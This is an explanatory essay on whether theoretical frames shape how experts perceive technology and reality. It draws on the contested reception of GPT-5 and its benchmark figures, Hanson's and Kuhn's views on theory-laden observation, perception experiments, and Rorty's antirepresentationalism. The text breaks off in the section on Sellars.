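# Do Frames and Paradigms Shape What Experts See in Technological Change, and Can Reality Be Tracked Objectively?

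## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Experts who study the same technology often describe both its present state and its future differently. One explanation, which philosophers of science have debated since the late 1950s, is that experts' concepts, training and background assumptions determine which facts they notice and how they interpret them. Stronger versions hold that these assumptions change what experts see, or that they help bring about the facts themselves. Opponents accept that everyone starts from assumptions, but say that measurement, argument and failed predictions can force people to change them. The classic examples come from physics and astronomy, and disagreements among artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now provide new ones.

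### One release, three readings

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5, a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text and generates new text). Its predecessor, GPT-4, had come out in March 2023, and many people expected a large improvement. Asked whether scaling laws still held, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they "absolutely" did, Fortune (2025) reported. Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers add data and computing power.

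Many commentators drew the opposite conclusion. Within five days, The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), by the computer scientist Cal Newport, presented GPT-5 as the latest sign that progress on language models had stalled. Newport gave his explanation in a companion post on his own site, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* On his account, GPT-3 and GPT-4 owed their gains to pretraining, in which companies trained larger models on more text. Some time after GPT-4, the companies saw diminishing returns and turned to post-training, which refines an already pretrained model for particular kinds of task. Scores on particular tests kept rising, but he argued that general usefulness did not rise with them. Some early testers gave similar reports. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford picked out people with good records of judging models in their own fields, including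 a mathematician who found no noticeable improvement for his work, and took the consensus to be that GPT-5 was an incremental improvement.

Measurements give a second reading. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The tasks are mostly software tasks. In the table METR (2026) published in January, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes at a 50% success rate, against 121 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The uncertainty is large (117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5, 74 to 201 for o3). GPT-5 was also ahead on METR's older set of tasks, at 138 minutes against 94. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, where GPT-5 scores 150.00, a new high above o3-pro's 147.51. Epoch AI explains that the scale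 is arbitrary and that its designers set GPT-5 at 150 to give it a convenient range, so only the order of models and the distances between them are meaningful.

How large the distance looks depends on which earlier model GPT-5 is compared with. GPT-5 scored about 2.5 index points above a two-month-old model and almost 24 points above the GPT-4 of March 2023. On launch day Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that runs its own tests, reported a new high but said the gain over o3 was not comparable to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI compared the numbered generations and reported that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, while GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. In *GPT-5*, the newsletter writer Zvi insisted that progress was rapid and quoted the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought the year to April 2025 had brought a bigger jump than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. People who trusted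 the tests could therefore call GPT-5 a small step or a large one without getting the numbers wrong.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, read the release in a third way. They saw GPT-5 as a good example of developers shifting their effort from models to products. Its main novelty was a switch that automatically passes some questions to a slower "thinking" model, a kind of model that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users had been using on any given day. They found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 was winning people over to their own view that AI will change society slowly. That view rests on how slowly people and institutions adopt technology, whatever the models can do. They argued that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough the next morning should change how sympathetic anyone is to it.

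Frames may not explain all of this disagreement, because the name GPT-5 covered several models and settings, and some of the people who disagreed had not used the same one. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, as saying that a person asking "GPT-5" sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, possibly within one conversation. GPT-5 topped the Artificial Analysis ranking at its highest setting but fell below GPT-4.1, an older model, at its lowest, so two testers with identical assumptions could have given opposite reports.

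### Four claims about frames

What remains after that correction could support claims of very different strength.

The mildest claim is that **frames direct attention**. Someone who regards a model release as a scientific result looks up test scores, while someone who regards it as a product launch looks at who uses it and for what. Hardly anyone disputes that this happens, but the claim could still be false in a given case. Researchers could test it by giving critics and enthusiasts the same file on GPT-5 and recording which pages they opened and what they remembered a week later. If both groups opened and remembered the same things, their frames would not be directing their attention. Even where the claim is true, it does little to undermine objectivity, because colleagues can point out the pages someone skipped.

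A stronger claim is that **frames determine what evidence means**, so that people who agree on the evidence still differ over what follows from it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, told Newport that he did not hear many companies call the 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024, "even though the 2025 models perform better on benchmarks" (standard tests). He accepted the scores but denied that they showed the models were more useful. An experiment could test the claim by asking people from opposed camps for their estimates before and after they see a result they all accept as accurate. If their estimates moved in the same direction and by about the same amount, the evidence would mean the same to all of them, which would refute the claim. The participants would have to share what they know first, because someone who knows how companies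 use AI will rightly draw different conclusions from someone who doesn't, and that difference comes from knowledge rather than frames.

Another claim is that **frames alter perception itself**, so that two observers with different theories see or hear the same object differently before either draws any conclusion. The GPT-5 dispute is hardly relevant here, since nobody supposes that the numeral 214 looks different to Marcus. A person who reads a chatbot's answer and seems to hear a mind at work is a closer example, but that could be a quick judgment based on an ordinary perception. Experiments can distinguish changes in perception from changes in judgment. The claim would be false if a person's theory changed only what they report, remember or guess, and never what they can tell apart by looking.

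The boldest claim is that **frames help to make the facts**. This is plainly true of some facts, such as share prices, which depend on what buyers and sellers believe. Marcus (2026), in *Sam Altman and the day Nvidia’s meteoric rise came to an end*, dated the end of the boom in AI shares to the launch of GPT-5. The chipmaker Nvidia traded at about 181 dollars that day and at 177 six months later. His claim that GPT-5 caused the plateau is conjecture, and plenty else happened in those months. GPT-5's ability to repair a particular piece of software does not depend on what people believe about it. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* described the talk of a wall as wrong and also as "a potent example of expectations shaping reality", a phrase that conflates AI's progress with the coverage of it. Expectations shaped the coverage, and perhaps investment and policy through it,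 but they did not change the test scores.

A limited version of the claim, that one kind of fact depends on a frame, fails if facts of that kind stay the same however people classify them and whatever they believe about them. The unlimited version, that every fact depends on a frame for its existence, has trouble when a result contradicts a shared expectation. As a small example, many people expected a leap from GPT-5, but their expectation did not produce one. Defenders of the unlimited version can reply that somebody chose the category "leap". That is true, but it does not explain why the results fell outside that category.

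It is easy to mistake evidence for the milder claims as support for the bolder ones. If two experts quote different figures, for example, that is no evidence that different facts are true for each of them.

### Frame, paradigm, mental model, worldview

The sociologist Erving Goffman did much to popularize the word "frame". In *Frame Analysis* (1974), he studied how people work out what is going on around them. A frame is a set of assumptions about what kind of situation one is in and what is relevant in it. For example, a man running down a street with a bag may be a thief, a late traveller or an actor in a film, and a bystander who decides it's a film will start looking for the camera. Similarly, people can frame GPT-5 as a scientific milestone or as a product launch. People switch frames easily, often several times in an hour.

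A mental model is a person's internal account of how something works, used to explain and predict it. Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people carry a small-scale mental model of the outside world and try out actions on it before taking them. Philip Johnson-Laird extended the idea to reasoning in *Mental Models* (1983). In his theory, a person imagines a situation in which the premises are true, draws a conclusion from it, and then searches for another situation in which the premises are still true but the conclusion is false. Newport offers a mental model when he compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. Working through the comparison gives the prediction that tuning will bring modest gains and that a much faster machine will require building a new car. A frame on its own directs attention to the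 engine without giving such a prediction.

The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean the exemplary achievements and shared commitments that guide a research community. Newcomers acquire a paradigm through training. AI writers use the word more loosely. Wildeford, for example, means something closer to a recipe when he says that the paradigm of 2023 was to take a model and make it bigger.

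A worldview is a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence and predictions that support one another. This definition follows Narayanan and Kapoor, who also include tools of inquiry and possibly values. They present "normal technology" and impending superintelligence as rival worldviews, and observe that each can seem almost a tautology to the people who hold it. The mutual support makes a worldview harder to test than a mental model. Newport's car analogy, for example, makes a wrong prediction if tuned models turn out to improve enormously, and he would then have to revise or abandon it. Someone who holds a worldview has more ways to accommodate a failed prediction, such as reinterpreting the evidence or redefining a term. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges a drawback of this mutual support, which is that if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong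 wholesale than slightly wrong.

### Three things "objective" can mean

People who ask whether anyone can know reality objectively may have any of three standards in mind. A belief can be objective because it **matches a reality independent of us**. For example, whether GPT-5 would complete a given programming task in half of its attempts doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. A belief can also be objective because it **survives criticism from every side**. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so people who distrust the 214-minute figure can check the calculation, and in March 2026 METR itself corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Finally, a belief can be objective because it **predicts successfully** for anyone who uses it.

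A conclusion can meet one of these standards and fail another. Ptolemaic astronomers predicted the positions of the planets tolerably well for more than a thousand years, even though they wrongly placed the Earth at the center. A false conclusion can survive criticism because its critics share a blind spot, and a lucky guess can match reality without any support. Frames also affect the three standards differently. If frames help to make the facts, the idea of matching an independent reality is hard to defend, but successful prediction might still be possible. If frames only direct attention, a community with many different frames should be better at criticism than a uniform one, since its members will look in different places.

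Comparing GPT-5 with earlier generations, Epoch AI stated that there is "no single, objective measure" of long-term AI improvement. Several measures are available, and reasonable people will choose differently among them, so it helps to ask which one a claim relies on. Their choice does not change the fact that GPT-5 completes tasks on which GPT-4 failed.

### Tracking the present and predicting the future

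A person's beliefs track the facts when the beliefs would have been different if the facts had been different. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this idea central to his account of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), which adds two conditions to true belief. If a statement were false, the person would not believe it, and if circumstances were somewhat different but the statement were still true, the person would still believe it. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock fails the first condition, because the clock would have shown the same time an hour later.

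The test is useful because it covers more than whether somebody was right. According to Newport, Marcus had been predicting a disappointing GPT-5 for years. He might have written something else if the model had been a triumph, and Altman, who had a product to sell, might have told reporters that the scaling laws had failed if they had. But their statements alone give little reason to think so. METR's number does better on the test, because it would have been lower if GPT-5 had failed more of the longer tasks. This is true even though the measurers chose the tasks, just as a thermometer responds to heat whichever scale it uses.

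Tracking works only within a range, however. METR warns on its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Past that point, two models of quite different ability could receive much the same figure. Tracking must also be judged against a particular question. Narayanan and Kapoor would have kept their long-run view whether GPT-5 had triumphed or flopped, but this is not a failure to track, because their view concerns adoption. The fair test is whether they would change their minds if firms and public bodies reorganised around AI much faster than they expect.

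This applies most directly to the present, because nobody's belief can respond to an event that has not happened. A forecast can respond only to present conditions that also shape the outcome, and that link may not hold. A forecaster can therefore track the present well and still predict badly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 published a forecast of the years to 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his social predictions, overall, did not even point in the right direction.

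The claim that AI had stalled in August 2025 mixed the two kinds of question. It was a poor forecast of test scores. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150.00 to 162.48 in the ten months after GPT-5, close to the average of 14 points a year since September 2024, and a separate Epoch AI analysis found that growth had sped up around April 2024. The claim was also about the present, that newer models were not much more useful to the companies paying for them. A rise in the index could not settle that, because it requires evidence about use. But Narayanan and Kapoor report that the rival camps cannot agree on how fast people are adopting AI now, and that each side has grown more certain of its interpretation as more data have come in.

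## Hanson and Kuhn: does theory change what a trained observer sees?

The claim that frames alter perception itself goes back to Ludwik Fleck, a bacteriologist in Lwów, then a Polish city. In 1935 he published a short book in German, later translated as *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact*. He argued that scientists belong to thought collectives, groups of people who regularly exchange ideas, and that each collective has a thought style, meaning a readiness to perceive some things and not others. A beginner at the microscope sees a muddle of shapes. With training he learns to recognise a kind of bacterium at a glance, but he also becomes worse at seeing whatever doesn't fit the forms he has learned. Thomas Kuhn was one of the book's few readers, and in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he acknowledged that it anticipated many of his own ideas.

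### Tycho and Kepler at dawn

In *Patterns of Discovery* (1965, first published in 1958), Norwood Russell Hanson imagined the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe on a hill at dawn. Kepler thinks the earth moves around a fixed sun, while Tycho thinks the sun moves around a fixed earth. Hanson asked whether they see the same thing in the east.

Hanson answers both yes and no. Both men look at the same object, the same light reaches their eyes, and each would draw the same bright disc on a horizon and recognise the other's drawing. Hanson says the question would not be worth asking if they didn't have this much in common. But he doesn't think the state of their eyes settles it. He argues that seeing is an experience that a person has, and that "cameras, and eye-balls, are blind". A drugged or distracted man can fail to see the sun even though his retina registers it perfectly well.

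Hanson rejects the natural reply that Tycho and Kepler have the same visual experience and interpret it differently. He argues that interpreting is an activity that takes time. A historian can be halfway through interpreting a war, but nobody is ever halfway through interpreting a line drawing of a cube as a box seen from above. When the viewer suddenly sees the box from below instead, the lines on the page have not changed, any sketch of them would come out the same, and the viewer has not done any thinking. Hanson concludes that the organisation of the experience has changed. He compares organisation to the plot of a story, which is not another detail in the story. He regards instantaneous interpretation as an invention that philosophers use to protect a theory.

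Hanson then adds what he calls "seeing that". Someone who sees a bird in the sky sees that it won't suddenly start doing vertical rolls. Anyone who sees an X-ray tube sees at least that it would smash if dropped on stone, and a physicist also sees that it would affect a photographic plate placed under it. At dawn Tycho sees that the sun is beginning its daily journey, while Kepler sees that the earth is turning him back towards the sun. Hanson says this knowledge is part of seeing from the start rather than added afterwards, and in this sense he calls seeing a "theory-laden" undertaking.

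Hanson's argument is persuasive as an account of what people mean by "see", but weaker as an account of what goes on in Tycho's head. If "seeing an X-ray tube" includes knowing how X-ray tubes behave, then by definition a physicist sees one and a baby doesn't, even if the tube looks the same to both. People's experience does change when the reversing cube flips, but the drawing fits both readings equally well, and people can flip it without changing their minds about anything. Hanson admits that the sun is not a figure of this kind. He also discusses a drawing that can be seen as a bird or an antelope, and asks whether people who had only ever seen birds could see the antelope. That would be a much better test, but he leaves the question unanswered.

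### Kuhn's stars, planets and pendulums

Kuhn built the idea into a theory of how science changes. Most research is what he calls normal science, in which a community takes its foundations for granted and solves puzzles by modelling them on ones it has already solved. Training in normal science narrows what scientists look for, but it also gives them precise expectations, which let them notice anomalies, results that violate those expectations. Kuhn held that the more precise and far-reaching a paradigm is, the more easily scientists can detect its failures. When serious anomalies persist despite every attempt to deal with them, the community usually goes through a crisis and may adopt a new paradigm.

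Kuhn uses his strongest language in the chapter *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, where he says that scientists with a new paradigm see new things when they look with familiar instruments in places they have looked before. His first example is Uranus. Between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star at least seventeen times in positions where Uranus must have been. One of the best of them saw it on four successive nights in 1769 and did not notice that it had moved. Twelve years later William Herschel, using a much better telescope he had built himself, noticed that the object had a disc, which was odd for a star. He looked again, found that it moved, and announced that it was a comet. Attempts to fit a comet's orbit failed for several months before Anders Lexell suggested that it was a planet.

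Kuhn compares this to a shift of vision, but two features of the story count against that reading. Herschel had a better telescope, so he received different light than the earlier observers did, and that alone could explain why he noticed the disc. The earlier observers had also recorded the planet's position correctly, even though they took it for a star, and astronomers later found those records in old catalogues and used them to calculate its orbit. The four nights of 1769 are better evidence for Kuhn, because the movement was there to be noticed, though they suggest that the observer didn't compare his own entries.

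In a second example, Western astronomers began to report new stars, and comets moving among the planets, in the half-century after Copernicus, sometimes using instruments as simple as a piece of thread. Chinese astronomers, whose cosmology allowed the heavens to change, had recorded new stars and sunspots much earlier. Kuhn doubts that the timing of the Western reports was an accident, and he may well be right. But earlier Western astronomers, who thought the heavens unchanging, might have failed to look, or might have seen a new star and not thought it worth writing down. The records don't show whether one of these explanations is right or whether the sky came to look different to astronomers.

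In Kuhn's pendulum example, an Aristotelian who looked at a stone swinging on a string saw a body struggling to reach its resting place, so the relevant quantities were its weight, the height to which someone had raised it, and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo saw a body that came close to repeating the same motion for ever, so he measured the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Only Galileo's measurements could lead to his laws. But he also reported that the time per swing stays the same however wide the swing, even up to 90 degrees. A swing that wide actually takes about 18% longer than a very small one. Kuhn says that Galileo's view of the pendulum made him see more regularity than is there, and that his successors had to correct this. The frame affected what Galileo measured and reported but not how the pendulum moved, and physicists working within his own tradition found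 the error.

Kuhn called rival paradigms incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure. He later explained that scientists learn to sort things into groups, and that a revolution moves some things from one group to another while the groups keep their names. Before Copernicus, "planet" covered the sun and the moon but not the earth. Many eighteenth-century chemists counted salt dissolved in water as a chemical compound, and John Dalton's atomic theory led chemists to count it as a mixture. Two chemists could look at the same beaker and use the same words to mean different things, with no neutral vocabulary in which to settle their disagreement.

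Kuhn wrote that the world stays the same when a paradigm changes, but that the scientist afterwards works in a different one. He admitted that he found this way of talking difficult. He was also careful about what psychology experiments could show. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows which card the subject was shown, and so can show that the subject's perception has shifted. Scientists have no such authority to consult about nature, so Kuhn said the experiments could be no more than suggestive.

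### What Kuhn refined after 1962

In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn said his fundamental views were unchanged, but he revised a good deal. He admitted that he had used "paradigm" both for a community's shared commitments as a whole and for the exemplar, a concrete solved problem that students learn to imitate. He considered the exemplar the deeper idea. A physics student who works through enough problems learns to see an inclined plane and a pendulum as similar, often without being able to state a rule for the similarity.

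He also replaced the talk of changing worlds with a distinction between stimuli and sensations. Two people who look in the same direction from the same place receive nearly the same stimuli, but they become aware of them only after a lot of neural processing, which is partly shaped by education. If two groups have systematically different sensations, they live "in some sense" in different worlds. He had no doubts about the stimuli, but he presented the rest as a hypothesis about vision that should be investigated experimentally. He also thought that very few ways of seeing work well enough to last. A group that couldn't tell wolves from dogs would not survive in many places, and physicists who couldn't recognise an electron's track would not last as physicists.

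Kuhn conceded that talk of seeing electric currents was a metaphor he would eventually have to replace. But he insisted that a trained physicist looking into a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave trails of droplets, literally sees particle tracks where a layman sees droplets.

Kuhn complained that philosophers had misread incommensurability to mean that rival scientists cannot communicate or have no good reasons for choosing a theory. He held that rivals share most of their language and their everyday world, and can learn to translate when communication breaks down. They also share values such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness, but they may weigh them differently, so no procedure forces everyone to the same choice. Kuhn thought later theories were better than earlier ones at solving puzzles, and he called himself a convinced believer in progress. But he would not say that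 later theories come closer to describing what is "really there", because he thought nobody could explain that phrase independently of some theory.

Kuhn's later work moved further towards language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* notes that incommensurability was among the ideas he transformed. In a 1983 passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* (2019), he says that people have to learn many scientific terms "in clusters" and cannot define them one at a time. This version of incommensurability does not concern vision, and Donald Davidson's objection to the idea of conceptual schemes applies to it more directly than any experiment on perception does.

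*What Is Kuhn's Problem?* draws on Hanson to argue that Kuhn treats scientists' reasoning as a consequence of how they see things, when reasoning can also make new ways of seeing possible. The discovery of Uranus seems to support this criticism. Lexell made his suggestion after months of failed calculation, and the object need not have looked any different to him when he made it.

### Meanings, eyes and instruments

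These examples mix several ways a theory can affect an observation. Semantic theory-ladenness concerns the words of the report. For example, "planet" meant something different to a follower of Ptolemy and a follower of Copernicus, even if the sky looked the same to both. Perceptual theory-ladenness concerns the experience itself, so it would require that the sky looked different to them. Semantic theory-ladenness is common and doesn't imply the perceptual kind.

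Theory can also enter through the equipment, as in some of Kuhn's best examples. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both tested samples of the gas we now call oxygen with a standard test of the goodness of air. They mixed two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. Ordinary air left about one volume, and chemists had learned from experience to expect more from any other gas. Oxygen also left about one volume, so both men took it for air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained. Both men had seen and measured the original result accurately, but the test relied on the assumption that no gas could behave as oxygen does.

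X-rays shocked people for a related reason, although accepted theory did not rule them out. Many laboratories already used the kind of equipment with which Wilhelm Röntgen found them in 1895, so other physicists must have been producing X-rays for some time without knowing it, and they had to redo some of their finished work. Chemists studying uranium used tests aimed mainly at heavy elements, so for almost five years they failed to recognise the lighter elements produced by fission. Such errors can persist for a long time, but a different test can expose them.

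### The black four of hearts

Kuhn thought that an experiment by the Harvard psychologists Bruner and Postman (1949), reported in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, deserved to be much better known. They showed 28 students five playing cards each, one at a time, using a device that precisely controlled how long each card was visible. Between one and four of the five were trick cards with the colours reversed, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Exposures began at 10 milliseconds and rose to one second. After each exposure, the student reported everything he had seen or thought he had seen, and two correct answers in a row counted as recognition.

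Students recognised normal cards after 28 milliseconds on average and trick cards after 114. By 350 milliseconds they had recognised every normal card, while at a full second they had still missed about 10% of the trick ones. Experience helped a great deal:

| What the student had already seen | Exposure needed to recognise a trick card |
|---|---|
| No cards | 360 ms |
| Normal cards only | 420 ms |
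| One trick card | 230 ms |
| Two or three trick cards | 84 ms |

These figures don't fit the overall average of 114 milliseconds if all of them are ordinary means of the same measurements. Every student saw at least one trick card and nobody saw more than four, so the lowest average the figures allow is about 190 milliseconds. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact times. Bruner and Postman warned that their design did not fully separate the effect of seeing trick cards from the effect of practice with the device.

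The mistakes are more informative than the averages. At some point, 27 of the 28 students reported a trick card as a normal one, and one of them called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half reported in-between colours for red spades and clubs, such as purple, brown or "black in red light", but only 15% did so for normal red cards painted the same red. Sixteen became confused, and one said he was no longer sure what a spade looked like.

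These students may have guessed a normal card rather than seen one. With only a few hundredths of a second to look, a student might catch the shape of a spade and hardly any colour. Black would then be a sensible guess, because every spade he had ever met was black, and he would give the same answer whether or not his expectations affected his vision. The purple cards are harder to explain as guesses, since nobody expects a purple spade, but a student who half-saw red and was confident of a spade might say purple because he was unsure of the colour. The experiment shows that expectation changes what people report from a brief glimpse, but not whether it changes what they see. Most students also overcame the expectation within a second. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity* lists only one replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome, and quotes their conclusion that the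 findings do not fit an interpretation of "resistance to incongruities".

In 2006 Thorsten Hansen and colleagues ran a more precise experiment along the lines of the card experiment. They asked people to adjust a picture of a banana until it looked grey, and people made it slightly blue, as if a truly grey banana still looked a little yellow to them. This seemed to be good evidence that knowledge changes how people see colour. In 2019 J. J. Valenti and Chaz Firestone tested it by asking people to pick the odd one out from a grey disc, a grey banana and a bluish banana. If grey bananas look yellowish and bluish bananas look grey, the grey banana should stand out, because the bluish one would match the disc. People picked the bluish banana instead, as they would if they saw the colours correctly.

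### The gorilla in the lung

A 2013 study of radiologists by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe is closer to the question than playing cards are, because it involves professional expertise. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of mistakes in reading scans, gives the numbers. Twenty-four experienced radiologists searched five sets of lung scans for nodules, small spots that may be cancer. Each set had between 100 and 500 images and about ten nodules. The researchers faded a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set over five consecutive images. Twenty of the 24 did not report it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye-tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it.

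This is a failure of attention. The radiologists were looking for small bright spots, and the gorilla was large and dark. Nothing in the study suggests that the gorilla looked to them like lung tissue, as the black three of hearts supposedly looked like a spade. Even the usual name for the effect, "inattentional blindness", may be too strong. Wolfe himself had suggested in 1999 that people may see such things and forget them at once. In five large experiments that Makaela Nartker and colleagues published in 2025, people who said they had noticed nothing unusual could still guess an unexpected object's location, colour or shape better than chance. Some of what looks like not seeing is therefore a reluctance to report, or a faint experience that people don't count as noticing.

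Medical training does not seem to be the cause either, because untrained people did even worse at the same task. None of them noticed the gorilla, according to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*. Skilled basketball players are also better than novices at noticing the gorilla in the basketball video. But the same paper reports an experiment in which professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla inside a print, probably because they had learned to ignore anything that doesn't help to match prints.

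Trained attention can also be automatic. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* found that when a chest X-ray with a nodule on one side was shown briefly, it drew radiologists' attention towards that side, even though the nodule was irrelevant to their task. It had no such effect on untrained people. Years of practice at finding nodules had changed where radiologists looked. Nodules are also 1.5 times as common in the right lung as in the left, but normal X-rays did not detectably draw radiologists' attention to the right. Inattentional blindness is a practical danger too. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, which found five papers on the effect in radiology, notes that spotting one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice another. Some of the experiments used medically important objects, such as a large breast mass.

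### Illusions that survive knowledge

The best-known argument against Hanson and Kuhn relies on the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, pointing outwards on one line and inwards on the other, and one line looks longer. It still looks longer to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal. Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and *Observation Reconsidered* (1984) that this shows the visual system cannot draw on most of what a person believes. He agreed that vision makes assumptions, for example about light and distance. But Tycho and Kepler would share those assumptions, because they are not part of astronomy, so the two could disagree about everything in the sky and still get the same result from their eyes.

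Paul Churchland replied in 1988 that perception is more plastic than one persistent illusion suggests. People can flip ambiguous figures at will, musicians hear things in a chord that others don't, and people who wear inverting goggles adapt to an upside-down world. He added that assumptions all humans share are still assumptions, so unanimity would not make observation neutral. Fodor responded by distinguishing immediate effects on perception from those that develop over years. He had never denied that training could affect perception. He wanted a case where coming to believe a theory changes how things look, and he did not think goggles or music lessons were examples of this.

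The goggles are weaker evidence than Kuhn and Churchland supposed. Kuhn wrote that the wearer's whole visual field eventually flips the right way up, but when David Linden and colleagues tested this in 1999, their participants learned to get about skilfully and still saw the world upside down. The cause of the Müller-Lyer illusion is also disputed. Studies from the 1960s found that people in some small-scale societies were much less susceptible to it than Americans, which suggested that growing up among straight-edged buildings might make people more susceptible. Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone argued against this in 2025, noting that animals also show the illusion, as do children born blind, almost as soon as surgery gives them sight. Fodor's example stands if they are right, and even if they are wrong, the influence on perception would come from years of living in a particular environment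 rather than from accepting a theory such as Copernicus's.

By then psychologists had reported a great many effects of belief, desire and mood on vision. Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed this literature in *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016) and claimed that none of it was convincing. They listed six pitfalls. Researchers often look only for results that would confirm the effect, and don't check cases where it should disappear. They also mistake judgments for perceptions. Participants guess what the study is about, which can affect their answers. In one experiment, people wearing a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper, but Frank Durgin and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they gave people an unrelated reason for wearing the backpack. The other three pitfalls are that pictures can differ in simple features such as contrast, people can shift their attention,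 and tests meant to measure sight can measure memory or recognition instead.

The card experiment is open to several of these objections because it measured perception by verbal reports of glimpsed cards. In one of many replies published alongside the review, Gary Lupyan objected to setting attention aside, because attention may be one of the ways in which knowledge affects what people see. In a 2013 experiment with Emily Ward, he had shown that hearing a word such as "pumpkin" helped people detect a hidden picture of a pumpkin by making them more sensitive to the picture, not just readier to say yes. Jessica Witt and colleagues described an effect that they said avoids all six pitfalls, in which a ball in a computer game looks faster to players who have a smaller paddle to block it with. If they are right, what people can do affects what they see, but this gives Hanson little support. Lupyan's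 point is better, but a word that makes a pumpkin easier to find where there is one improves perception, and this gives no reason to think that people with different theories see incompatible things.

### What this evidence supports

There is strong evidence that frames direct attention, including among trained people doing their own jobs. It also supports the claim that frames determine what evidence means. Priestley's measurement was sound, but he drew the wrong conclusion from it because of what he and his colleagues assumed about gases. This evidence is mostly historical, and nobody ran a controlled comparison of Priestley with a chemist who held different assumptions. But the evidence is plentiful, and the sources of error are clear.

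Whether frames alter perception itself depends on what a frame is. Long practice does change what people can tell apart. Adults who grew up speaking only Japanese, for example, often have trouble hearing the difference between the English sounds "r" and "l". Kuhn's exemplars work through this kind of practice, so his 1969 hypothesis is better supported than Hanson's dawn scene. There is no good evidence that accepting a new theory, without the practice, changes how anything looks. Disagreement between experts who hold different theories is therefore much more likely to come from attention, meaning or the choice of test, all of which they can discuss with one another.

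None of this supports the claim that frames create the facts, because Uranus followed the same orbit whether astronomers called it a star, a comet or a planet. The positions they recorded while misidentifying it later helped other astronomers calculate that orbit.

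## Rorty: why knowledge is not accurate representation

In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Rorty (1931–2007) argued against representation, the idea that a thought or sentence is a copy or picture of a reality outside it. For the early sightings of Uranus, for example, it is natural to say that the positions astronomers recorded matched the planet and the word "star" did not. Rorty accepted the astronomy but thought that talk of matching adds nothing to it. In his view, nobody has ever compared a belief with the bare world. Astronomers compare a belief with other beliefs, including those they acquire by looking through a telescope.

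Smith (2022), in *Antirepresentationalism Before and After Rorty*, places Rorty in a tradition of rejecting the idea that knowledge is accurate representation, which goes back to the American pragmatists William James and John Dewey. Dewey mocked what he called the spectator theory of knowledge, in which the knower observes without taking part. Smith thinks Rorty's views are less scandalous than they once were because so many people now accept them, including cognitive scientists who hold that brains evolved to control action rather than to represent the environment.

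### How the mind became a mirror

Rorty's argument starts with history, which James Tartaglia retells in an essay with the same title as Rorty's book, *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*. In the seventeenth century, intellectuals began to take literally an old metaphor of the mind as a mirror. This helped justify science in disputes such as Galileo's with the church over whether the earth moved, because if all knowledge begins with reflections of the world inside each person's mind, scientists were right to rely on observation and reason. But the mirror seemed to be a different kind of thing from whatever it reflects, which made it hard to see how minds and bodies affect each other. And if people see only the reflections, they can't check whether the reflections are accurate. On Rorty's account, Immanuel Kant turned these puzzles into a discipline for working out when minds represent the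 world correctly, and so which claims to knowledge deserve respect.

Tartaglia disputes the claim about Kant, arguing that Plato already worried about the difference between appearance and reality, as did philosophers outside Europe who had never heard of Plato. This seems right, but the case against the mirror depends on two arguments from the 1950s, not on who invented the image.

### Sellars and Quine

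Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), argued that experience gives a person no knowledge before they have learned any concepts. To know that something is red, a person needs the concept of red, and people have to learn concepts. If having a sensation of red amounted to knowing that something is red, a newborn would know it without learning anything.

The defender of the given can retreat to a more cautious report, such as "it looks green to me". Sellars answered with a story about a young man who sells ties and has only ever seen them in ordinary daylight. When the shop installs electric light, he calls a blue tie green. A customer takes him outside to see it in daylight, and in time he learns to say that the tie only looks green indoors. So even the cautious report depends on his knowing what it is for a thing to be green and in what light to judge it. The sensation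 helps cause his belief, but to justify the belief he has to give a reason, which is something he could state. Rorty thought that philosophers since John Locke had confused causing a belief with justifying it.

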